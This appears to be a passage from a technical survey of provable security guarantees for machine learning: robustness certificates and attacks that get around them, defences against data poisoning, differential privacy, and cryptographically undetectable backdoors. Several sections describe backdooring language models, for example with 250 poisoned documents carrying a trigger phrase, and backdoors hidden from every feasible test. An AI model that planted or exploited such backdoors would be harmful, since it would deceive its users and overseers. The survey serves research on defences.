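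Under every practical distance measure, a change of meaning is, for some inputs, no larger than a harmless change. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moves the picture an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same l2 size, spread over the whole picture, is imperceptible. Any ball around the original photograph that contains the noisy picture therefore also contains the pineapple.

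The lemma still allows a smaller ball that contains only harmless changes but omits many others. Certificates for such a ball can still be useful. But shrinking the ball to satisfy the first condition makes the second harder to satisfy, because more of the attacker's options lie outside it.

Mangal and colleagues largely accept the difficulty but see it as a reason to keep working with norms, which at least allow proofs. In their view, nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. A defender could let a second network judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker could then try to fool both networks at once.

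### Natural-looking changes outside the ball

Even a slight change in lighting can move an image outside a certified ball. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 10 levels out of 255 barely alters how it looks, but puts it at an l2 distance of about 15 from the original. The largest radius in the LipNeXt results described earlier was 1.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built the Shadow Attack around such changes. It does not limit the norm of the change, but it penalises three things that people notice: shifts in the average colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting changes look like soft shading.

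The attack is also designed to get the wrong answer certified. Randomised smoothing certifies an answer when a network gives it for most noisy copies of an image, so the program adjusted the shading until the network gave the same wrong answer for hundreds of noisy copies at once. In one example, the classifier mistook a black swan for a hook. The table gives the average certified radii for ordinary and attacked images.

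| Images | Noise level | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certificates than the ordinary images at every noise level. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest level, and only narrowly. The ImageNet attack may have been weaker than it could have been because the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each image to save computation.

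All of these certificates were true, but the original images lay outside the radii they covered.

The results also rule out using a small certified radius as a sign that an image has been attacked. On CIFAR-10 at noise 0.5, a defender who rejected images with small radii would mostly reject ones that had not been attacked. On ImageNet at higher noise, attacked images did have small radii on average, as one might expect if they sit close to a boundary between classes.

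Interval methods did no better. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks that others had trained for certified robustness at 8/255. On average, these networks gave correct, certified answers on about 28% of ordinary images and wrong, certified answers on about 33% of attacked images.

### Rotations, and what robustness to one change can cost

Rotations and shifts can lie outside small norm balls because they move edges, which can change individual pixels a lot. Shifting a digit by one pixel can turn a pixel at its edge from black to white, the largest change possible in the l-infinity norm, though the digit looks the same.

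Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, measured how much this matters for networks with adversarial training, which have no certificates. An MNIST network trained against l-infinity changes was right 92.7% of the time under a strong l-infinity attack. Its accuracy was 0.6% when the attacker could instead rotate and shift the digit a little. The second attack was a simple search over 300 combinations of angle and shift for each image.

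On CIFAR-10, a network trained against l-infinity changes had 53.0% accuracy under the l-infinity attack and 18.5% under rotations and shifts. An undefended network had 25.9% accuracy under rotations and shifts, so the l-infinity training seems to have made the network more vulnerable to them.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that such a conflict is unavoidable for some data. Its example has two classes, +1 and −1, and each input consists of one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features is mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, but averages 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1. Their sum averages 200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class about 98% of the time.

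Now consider two attackers. The l-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04. The l1 attacker may change features by a total of 2. (The l1 norm is the sum of all the individual changes.)

- The l-infinity attacker can hardly affect the strong feature, but by moving every weak feature by 0.04 can turn an average sum of 200 into −200.
- The l1 attacker can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2.

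A classifier that uses the strong feature withstands the l-infinity attacker but always loses to the l1 attacker, and one that uses the weak features has the reverse problem. Combining the features doesn't help. When the l-infinity attacker alters an input of class +1, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones point to −1. When the l1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input of class −1, the result has exactly the same distribution, so a classifier can't distinguish the two cases. If it answers +1 on some share of these inputs, it is right that often against the l-infinity attacker and wrong that often against the l1 attacker. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the two error rates must average at least 50%, which is no better than a classifier that ignores its input.

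For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh treat the strong feature as a single pixel that the attacker can move to any of N places, such as the 49 places within three pixels in each direction. To withstand this, a classifier has to ignore all N places and rely on the weak features, which the l-infinity attacker controls. The smallest possible average error approaches 50% as N grows.

They caution that these data are much simpler than real images. People recognise a cat that is both slightly tilted and slightly grainy, so real pictures must contain features that survive both changes. The conflict still exists in practice, but it is often tolerable. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of change usually had 5% to 10% more error than networks trained against one. Rowe and colleagues' best combined CIFAR-10 network reached 76.0% accuracy under rotations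 and shifts and lost less than four percentage points under the l-infinity attack.

Attackers who combine changes are harder to stop. When Rowe and colleagues rotated and shifted each image and then added small l-infinity changes, accuracy fell to 3.5% for the network trained only against l-infinity changes and to 35.3% for the network trained against both kinds of change.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

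Researchers have tried several ways to widen the certified class, including certifying against more than one norm. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, found that on CIFAR-10 a network trained for l-infinity certificates at 8/255 had l2 certificates at radius 0.5 for only 6.0% of images. One trained for l2 certificates had no l-infinity certificates. Within the l2 ball, an attacker can change one number in the image by half of its full range, which is far more than the eight levels allowed in the l-infinity ball. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers equally can move each by only about 2.3 levels in the l2 ball, compared with eight in the l-infinity ball.

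Jiang and colleagues train one network on bounds for both norms, which raises the share of images certified for both. Some of the gain carries over to rotations, brightness changes and small patches, none of which they used in training. Randomised smoothing can also serve different norms, but according to *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), the best noise is Laplace for l1 and Gaussian for l-infinity. The defender therefore still has to decide which attacker to expect before choosing the noise.

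Other certificates cover a named transformation. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands. For a rotation, the attacker (or the weather) controls a single number, the angle, and each pixel's brightness depends on it. Their program, Super-DeepG, works in three steps:

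1. It computes the picture at a few sample angles and, for each pixel, fits one straight line below the sampled brightness values and one above.
2. It moves the lines apart by the most that the brightness could vary between samples, so that they enclose every angle in the range.
3. It passes the enclosed region to a standard verifier.

Splitting the range into small intervals makes the lines fit more closely. Cohen and colleagues certified 98% of MNIST images for every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, 65% of CIFAR-10 images for up to 10 degrees, and 18% of TinyImageNet images for up to 5 degrees. The MNIST proofs took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for the program's predecessor, which cannot use graphics processors. The method does not yet work for object detection, which is needed to detect runways.

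A range of angles is easier to justify than a radius, because engineers can know how far an aircraft tilts on approach. The first condition still applies, because a range that reached 180 degrees would include the rotation that turns a 6 into a 9.

Proofs of this kind can also quickly become harder to obtain as the range grows. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a verifier certified 76 of 100 images against shearing, a slanting distortion, at strength 0.1, but only 4 at strength 0.2. The verifier had a limit of 20 minutes per proof, so some of the uncertified images may also have been robust.

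More ambitious methods use data to estimate which changes are natural. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, find the 500 stored images most similar to the input, identify the directions in which these differ from one another, and add smoothing noise only in those directions. The certified region is then a stretched ellipsoid instead of a ball. On a task of detecting smiles in photographs of celebrities, their method achieved 92% certified accuracy at noise 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because, as the researchers acknowledge, the same noise setting produces changes of different sizes in the two methods.

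The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions, while a photograph can vary in many thousands. Even a tiny change in any other direction falls outside the ellipsoid, so an attacker who can edit single pixels can easily leave it. Niazi and colleagues target natural variation and don't claim to stop such an attacker. Some of the variations their noise produces also alter smiles. If a certificate for a smile detector covers pictures where the smile has gone, it guarantees a wrong answer for them, as the certificates for the altered digits did.

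*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead describes changes in words, such as a different colour, texture or background, and certifies how far each can go before the model's answer changes. In one example, making a samosa rounder leads the model to call it a gyoza, a kind of dumpling. Whether this is a mistake depends on when a rounded samosa stops looking like a samosa. The paper concedes that such changes have no standard numerical measure, so it relies on inspecting examples to judge whether the transformation matches the words.

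### Whether norm-ball certificates are worth having

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem their earlier point that a certificate does not reveal whether anyone has attacked the input. They conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Mangal and colleagues seem to contradict that theorem directly. They prove that if a classifier answers only when it can certify its answer, any input it answers "is not an adversarial example".

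The theorems are compatible because they concern different attackers. Mangal and colleagues assume an attacker who stays within the certified radius and so cannot have changed a certified answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the defender knows the attacker is limited in this way, but their own theorem sets no such limit. The Shadow Attack shows that this difference matters in practice.

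The charge of security theatre also rests on Cullen and colleagues' worry that users will drop other protections. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how users of certified classifiers behave. The risk also depends on how developers describe a certificate, and they can change that description without changing the mathematics.

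Mangal and colleagues defend norm-ball robustness as a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. They argue that a change people can't see should not alter the model's answer. Given the evidence above, this argument holds for small radii but fails for large ones, since meeting the requirement at a radius of 0.4 on MNIST would make a classifier worse.

They also call norm-ball robustness the bedrock for robustness to other changes. They are right in the sense that the angles between −30 and 30 degrees form a one-dimensional norm ball, and Cohen and colleagues' proofs reuse tools that others developed for pixels. It is less clear whether a network that withstands small pixel changes also withstands other changes. Jiang and colleagues found that some robustness carried over, whereas Rowe and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network became worse at handling rotations.

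A defender who wants to rely on a norm-ball certificate therefore has to check both conditions separately. To test the first, the defender can ask people to try to change an image's meaning without exceeding the limit, as Tramèr and colleagues did. If nobody succeeds, that is encouraging, but heuristic defences rest on the same kind of evidence, which is that the people who have tried to break them have failed so far. The second condition is a claim about what attackers will do.

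## Guarantees counted in training records: poisoning and privacy

A defender can avoid the problems of choosing a distance by counting training records instead. A record is one item in a training set, such as a labelled image or a web page, and the attacker may change a limited number of records in any way. Guarantees based on this count exist against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training data to change the trained model, and for privacy, where the concern is what a trained model reveals about its training records.

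### Removing outliers and bounding the damage

An attacker can often poison training data without breaking into a system. For example, anyone with an email account can mark messages as spam, and the email service may train its filter on those labels. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much harm such an attacker could do to a defender who deletes outliers and then trains a simple classifier on the remaining data.

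Their filter deletes records that lie too far from the centre of their class. Suppose the attacker adds poisoned records equal to a share s of the clean ones. Training selects the model with the lowest total loss, where loss measures how badly a model fits a record and is never negative. The selected model's total loss is therefore no higher than that of any other model θ on the same data. For every θ, this gives

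average loss of the trained model on clean data ≤ average loss of θ on clean data + s × (largest loss of θ on any record that passes the filter).

The right-hand side does not depend on which records the attacker adds, so the bound holds for every choice. A program searches for the θ that makes the bound smallest.

The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for the training loss to be close to the loss on new data. It also assumes that deleting outliers from the clean data has little effect on the model, because the derivation treats those records as if the defender had kept them.

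For a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, the error could not exceed 7% even with 30% poisoned records, and no attack tested raised it above 4%. On film reviews, however, adding only 3% poisoned records raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain many irrelevant words, which give an attacker more ways to get past the filter.

These results assume a filter that uses the true class centres. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may include poison, so an attacker can drag a centre towards the poisoned records. With 30% poison, this attack raised the error on 1s and 7s to 40%.

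Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using their method to compare defences at the design stage. Computing the bound requires clean data, which the owner of a deployed system presumably doesn't have. The bound also fails for neural networks, because training may not find the model with the lowest loss.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a guarantee that works for neural networks and needs neither assumption:

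1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each record into a number, assigns every training record to one of k parts.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

A record's hash depends only on that record, so inserting one record cannot move any of the others. It changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote, with 700 for "cat", 250 for "dog" and 50 for other classes. At worst, each inserted record turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead of 450 by two. After 224 insertions, whatever the records contain, "cat" still wins by at least 476 to 474. One more could produce a tie, which the attacker wins if the tie-breaking rule favours "dog".

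Altering a record is equivalent to removing one and inserting another, possibly in a different part. One alteration can therefore affect two parts, so the same vote withstands only 112 alterations. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and aims each record at a different part, because the calculation assumes this.

The table shows how many insertions or deletions Levine and Feizi could allow before certified accuracy fell to 50%.

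| Images | Parts | Insertions or deletions | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

With k parts, the guarantee cannot cover more than k/2 insertions, so a large budget needs many parts, which leaves each model little training data. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 digits and is right only half the time, although the majority vote is right 93% of the time. Learning to classify photographs from so few examples is harder, which is why the CIFAR-10 budgets are tiny.

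This guarantee avoids the main disputes about norm balls. A poisoner who changes only training data doesn't change the new input, so the input's true label stays the same. The guarantee also holds whether or not the poisoned records resemble real ones. The defender only has to judge how many records an attacker could plant.

In a backdoor attack, the poisoned records train the model to misbehave when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and the attacker later adds the trigger to an input. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting protects against this too, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks, where records are not independent of one another, by putting each connection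 or label in exactly one part.

### Attackers who need a fixed number of documents

For language models, an attacker may need to poison only a few records. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. 100 poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

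For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for these models would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. That assumption made attacks on large models look far less practical than they are.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and other behaviours can require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) found that a backdoor in a tool-using agent needed at least 750, though success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

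*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on a mathematical model of a single neuron. If the neuron cannot learn new features, an attacker whose share of the data shrinks by a factor of 10,000 must make the trigger 100 times stronger. If it can, it becomes a detector for the trigger, which then needs to be only 10 times stronger. In both cases the smaller share makes the attack harder, whereas Souly and colleagues saw almost no effect.

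Although a share of the dataset is therefore a poor measure of an attack, it can be a good measure of a defence. A defence that withstands a fixed share of poison withstands more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, while the attacker's number stays at 250. Voting has this property in principle. If a model needs n records to learn a task, a dataset of N records is enough to train N/n models, and their vote can withstand up to N/(2n) insertions. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do better by more than a constant factor if n is the smallest number of records from which any method can learn the task.

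Each model is weaker because it trains on only part of the data. To withstand 250 inserted documents, a defender needs at least 501 models, even if they all vote the same way. The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens, so each model would get about 520 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter used in those experiments, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on the whole dataset.

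### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, keep the larger model by splitting only the fine-tuning data. They made 500 copies of a pretrained model with one billion parameters and fine-tuned each copy on a different 100 of 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the models' vote select a different valid tool call. The maximum possible with 500 models is 250, so the models voted almost unanimously in such cases.

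This is close to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiments, but the defence would not have stopped that attack. Their attacker poisoned the pretraining data, which all 500 copies share. A backdoor from pretraining could give every copy the same fault, which the vote would not correct.

The ensemble selected the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But on a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay but would not reduce the total computation.

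In written answers, each word depends on the words before it, so a poisoner who changes an early word can change the whole answer. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify two properties. "Stability" means that no word in a stretch of text changes, and "validity" means that a particular harmful phrase does not appear. Validity is easier to guarantee, because the attacker has to win the vote for one specific word instead of any wrong word. It is also closer to what most defenders want, though they have to list the harmful phrases in advance.

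Voting can help even where its certificate does not apply. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to train models on human preferences, far more than an ensemble of 20 voting models could provably withstand. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the corresponding ensemble. This evidence is heuristic, and an attacker who adapted to the defence might succeed more often.

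Some of the largest recent budgets are for attackers who can change labels but not images. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) certified some answers on CIFAR-10 against 1,000 wrong labels (2% of the training set) without splitting the data. In their simplest model, which has two classes, every training image pushes the answer towards its own label with a strength that doesn't depend on the labels. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels of the images that contribute most to the answer. If five images push towards the right answer with strengths 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the total is 11. Flipping the first label reduces it to 3, and flipping the second as well makes it −3, so the answer withstands exactly one flip.

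This calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although it becomes more accurate for real networks as they get wider. It also assumes that the images are trustworthy, so it gives no protection against someone who uploads their own.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also question whether more parts are always better. Levine and Feizi's calculation assumes that a single bad record can change a model's vote, but with fewer parts, each model trains on more data, and changing its vote can take more than one bad record. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues accounted for this, one type of classifier withstood a median of 219 label flips with 10 parts and only 173 with 1,000.

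Other researchers want to certify ordinary training, without a vote. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives a sound and complete method. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses one framework to certify differential privacy, unlearning (removing a record's influence after training), and resistance to poisoning. Scale is a serious obstacle for such methods. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training records, and a method that tracks every possible value of a network's parameters became useless after a few training steps.

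### The definition of differential privacy

A survey about tax evasion shows how randomness can protect a record. Each person privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A tax evader says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else does so with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from an evader, but it doesn't prove that the person evaded tax. With enough answers, the researchers can still estimate how common evasion is.

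Differential privacy applies this idea to any randomised computation. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, state it for a training method M. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

If we ignore δ, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. In the survey this factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy.

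The second parameter, δ, allows for rare failures and must be very small. A program that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes somebody every time. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) shows that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n.

### Why new attacks do not weaken it

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule,

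odds after seeing the model = odds before × P(model | record included) / P(model | record left out).

With δ = 0, the last factor is at most e^ε. Side information, such as a leaked database or a conversation with the person's doctor, affects only the odds before. More computing power lets the attacker calculate the last factor more accurately but cannot increase it, as long as the noise in training is truly random. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) allows the attacker to start from any beliefs about the dataset, including that its records are related.

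The guarantee compares a world with the record to a world without it. As *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) puts it, the attacker "draws the same conclusions whether or not my data is included". Those conclusions can still cause harm. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums, but it would have done so even if that smoker had not taken part.

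Two further properties make the guarantee durable. Gaboardi's *Differential Privacy* calls the first resilience to post-processing, which means that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. If f is such a computation, then f(M(D)) falls in a set T exactly when M(D) is one of the models that f sends to T, and the definition already covers that event. Every attack on a released model, including any not yet invented, is a computation of this kind.

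The other property is composition. If a company releases one model with ε = 1 and another with ε = 2, both trained on the same records, the two together satisfy the definition with ε = 3, and their δ values also add up. Older ways of anonymising data can fail when releases are combined. If two hospitals each publish a list of illnesses for every age group, without names, someone who knows that a neighbour visited both may find only one illness on both lists for the neighbour's age. *Properties of DP* (2021) argues that a security guarantee should still hold when other programs are also running. The WPA2 guarantees lacked this property.

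Norm-ball certificates and differential privacy both have the form "for every attack a in A, system S keeps property P". A norm-ball certificate is strong because A is narrow, so an attacker can defeat its purpose by doing something outside A. Differential privacy places no limits on the attacker's knowledge, methods or computing power, but guarantees only a modest P. People can reasonably dispute whether P is worth having for a given ε, but they don't have to wonder whether attackers will stay within A. Differential privacy is the best example of a proof that ends an arms race, although it ends only the contest over what a model reveals about a single record.

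NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature and notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully. It also warns that a lack of standards makes vendors' claims hard to assess. In March 2025 it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to make assessing them easier.

### Training with clipped and noised gradients

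The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy changes ordinary training in a few places. At each step, the program:

1. selects a random batch of records;
2. computes a separate gradient for each record, which is the change to the parameters that would best reduce the loss on that record;
3. shortens every gradient longer than a limit C to length C;
4. adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to update the model.

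Clipping limits how much any one record can change the model, and the noise hides a change of that size. Patterns that many records share survive because their gradients add up. Random selection also strengthens privacy, since the attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. Composition gives ε and δ for the whole run, as long as the code samples records as the proof assumes.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch by this method. It was the largest open-weight language model trained that way when it was released. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, and the noise at each step had a standard deviation of 0.61C. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, so n is roughly 13 billion sequences and ε²/n is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰,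 which is larger than δ.

To test for memorisation, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never reproduced them, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model and Gemma 3 had memorised some text.

The protection came with a large loss of performance:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
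|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training recipe. The drop in performance is largest on TriviaQA, which makes sense if rare facts are hard to learn privately. The training program treats a fact that appears in only one or two documents much like a personal secret. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also measured lower factual accuracy when the models wrote about science topics, at 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

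### Repeated secrets and large values of ε

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each training sequence, not to a whole document or person. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, and a person may appear in thousands. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

Group privacy extends the definition to several records. Changing k records is the same as making k single-record changes, and each can multiply the likelihood ratio by up to e^ε, so the bound for the group is e^(kε). Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain secret was in the training data. The table shows how far a model with ε = 2 could raise this estimate, ignoring δ.

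| Records that contain the secret | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 55 | 5% |
| 3 | 403 | 29% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 10 | 485,000,000 | Over 99.999% |

A guarantee that protects a phone number well when it appears on one web page may therefore give it almost no protection when it appears on ten. The guarantee only sets an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, and a real attacker may learn much less. But a defender who counts on that is relying on attacks being weak, as with a heuristic defence.

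The failure term grows too. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the value of δ for a group of k records as

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

With VaultGemma's parameters, this passes 1 at 13 sequences. Since no probability exceeds 1, the formula then guarantees nothing, although a direct analysis of the training noise might give a better bound.

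A large ε weakens protection in the same way, even for a secret that appears only once. At ε = 10, the likelihood ratio for one record can reach 22,000, the same as for five records at ε = 2. So a company can truthfully advertise differential privacy while promising very little protection. To judge such a claim, a reader has to check ε, δ and the protected unit.

The defender could instead protect all of a person's records as one unit. This would cover secrets scattered across that person's own messages, but the defender would need to know which records belong to whom, which is often impossible on the public web. A person's phone number may also appear on pages that other people wrote.

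### Privacy as a defence against poisoning

Group privacy also limits poisoning, because planting k records counts as changing k records. Ma and colleagues prove that, with δ = 0, an attacker who does this can reduce the expected value of any non-negative measure of distance from their goal by a factor of at most e^(kε). Likewise, the attacker can raise the probability of a harmful outcome by at most the same factor. Suppose clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with a dangerous behaviour. At ε = 2, six poisoned records can raise this chance to at most 16%, but with seven the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attacker. To keep the chance below 1% against 250 poisoned records, ε would have to be below about 0.037.

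Ma and colleagues' own attacks succeeded once they could change enough records, but did less damage than the theory allows. Privately trained models may therefore resist poisoning better than they are guaranteed to, or better attacks may exist.

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) points out that differential privacy protects an overall measure, such as accuracy, whereas voting protects individual answers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) converts privacy guarantees into certificates for individual answers that hold when an attacker changes both the training data and the input, and tests them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These certificates require the trigger to stay within a fixed distance of the original input, so the defender again has to justify a radius.

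VaultGemma's guarantee is far too weak to rule out the attack that Souly and colleagues demonstrated. Their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill 410 of VaultGemma's sequences, and the general formula stops giving a guarantee at 13 sequences. The noise might still defeat the attack in practice, but only a test could show that. A developer also cannot count on finding a backdoor by inspecting the finished model, because cryptography can hide some backdoors from every feasible test.

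## Adversaries with limited computing power

Norm balls limit how far an attacker can change an input, and poisoning guarantees limit how many training records an attacker can change. Cryptographers usually limit the attacker's computing power instead, and allow any attack that a computer could finish in a realistic time. This makes the third premise, that the class can include the attacks that matter, much more likely to be true, because nobody has to guess which changes an attacker will make. However, it requires assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

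### Proofs that rest on a hard problem

Cryptographers call a program efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input or key, such as the cube. A typical proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose an efficient program could break the system.
2. Another efficient program could then use it as a component to solve some problem, such as finding the prime factors of a large number.
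3. No efficient program can solve that problem.
4. Therefore no efficient program can break the system.

Mathematicians can prove step 2, but step 3 is an assumption. Proving step 3 would also prove that NP contains problems no efficient program can solve, because anyone who guesses a secret key can quickly check the guess.

The encryption scheme described earlier, which combines a message with a keystream, shows the benefit of assuming that an attacker's computing power is limited. If the sender tossed a coin for every bit of the keystream and never reused it, the encrypted message would fit every possible message of that length equally well, so even unlimited computing power would reveal nothing. But sender and receiver would need to share a secret as long as everything they will ever send. A 128-bit key is far more convenient, but an attacker with unlimited power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys.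 At a billion billion keys per second, that would take about ten trillion years.

No amount of computing breaks the guarantees of norm-ball certificates, votes on partitioned data or differential privacy. Proofs that rely on hardness are weaker because they assume the attacker can't solve a particular computational problem in practice. They also protect whoever holds the secret. In encryption that is normally the defender, but an attacker can use the same tools.

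### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a company that trains a model for a client can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. In their example, a bank pays a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can adjust a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

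There are two main constructions, and their conditions differ:

| | Signature backdoor | Random-features backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any classifier | Random Fourier Features, a method whose first layer is random |
| What the supplier controls | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What the tester sees | The model's answer to any input | The parameters, the training data and the random numbers |
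| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |

A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone can check. The model with the signature backdoor gives the same outputs as the original unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester who found any input on which the two models differ would therefore have forged a signature. For the same reason, someone who has seen many doctored loan applications still can't produce a new one. The guarantee does not cover a tester who inspects the model's parameters.

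The random-features backdoor is hidden even from that tester. The supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but draws the first layer from a distribution with a secret pattern. To detect the backdoor, the tester would roughly have to distinguish an ordinary cloud of random points from one concentrated in slightly blurred, evenly spaced sheets perpendicular to a secret direction. In many dimensions, telling them apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, under a different assumption. They leave open whether other popular training methods allow such a backdoor.

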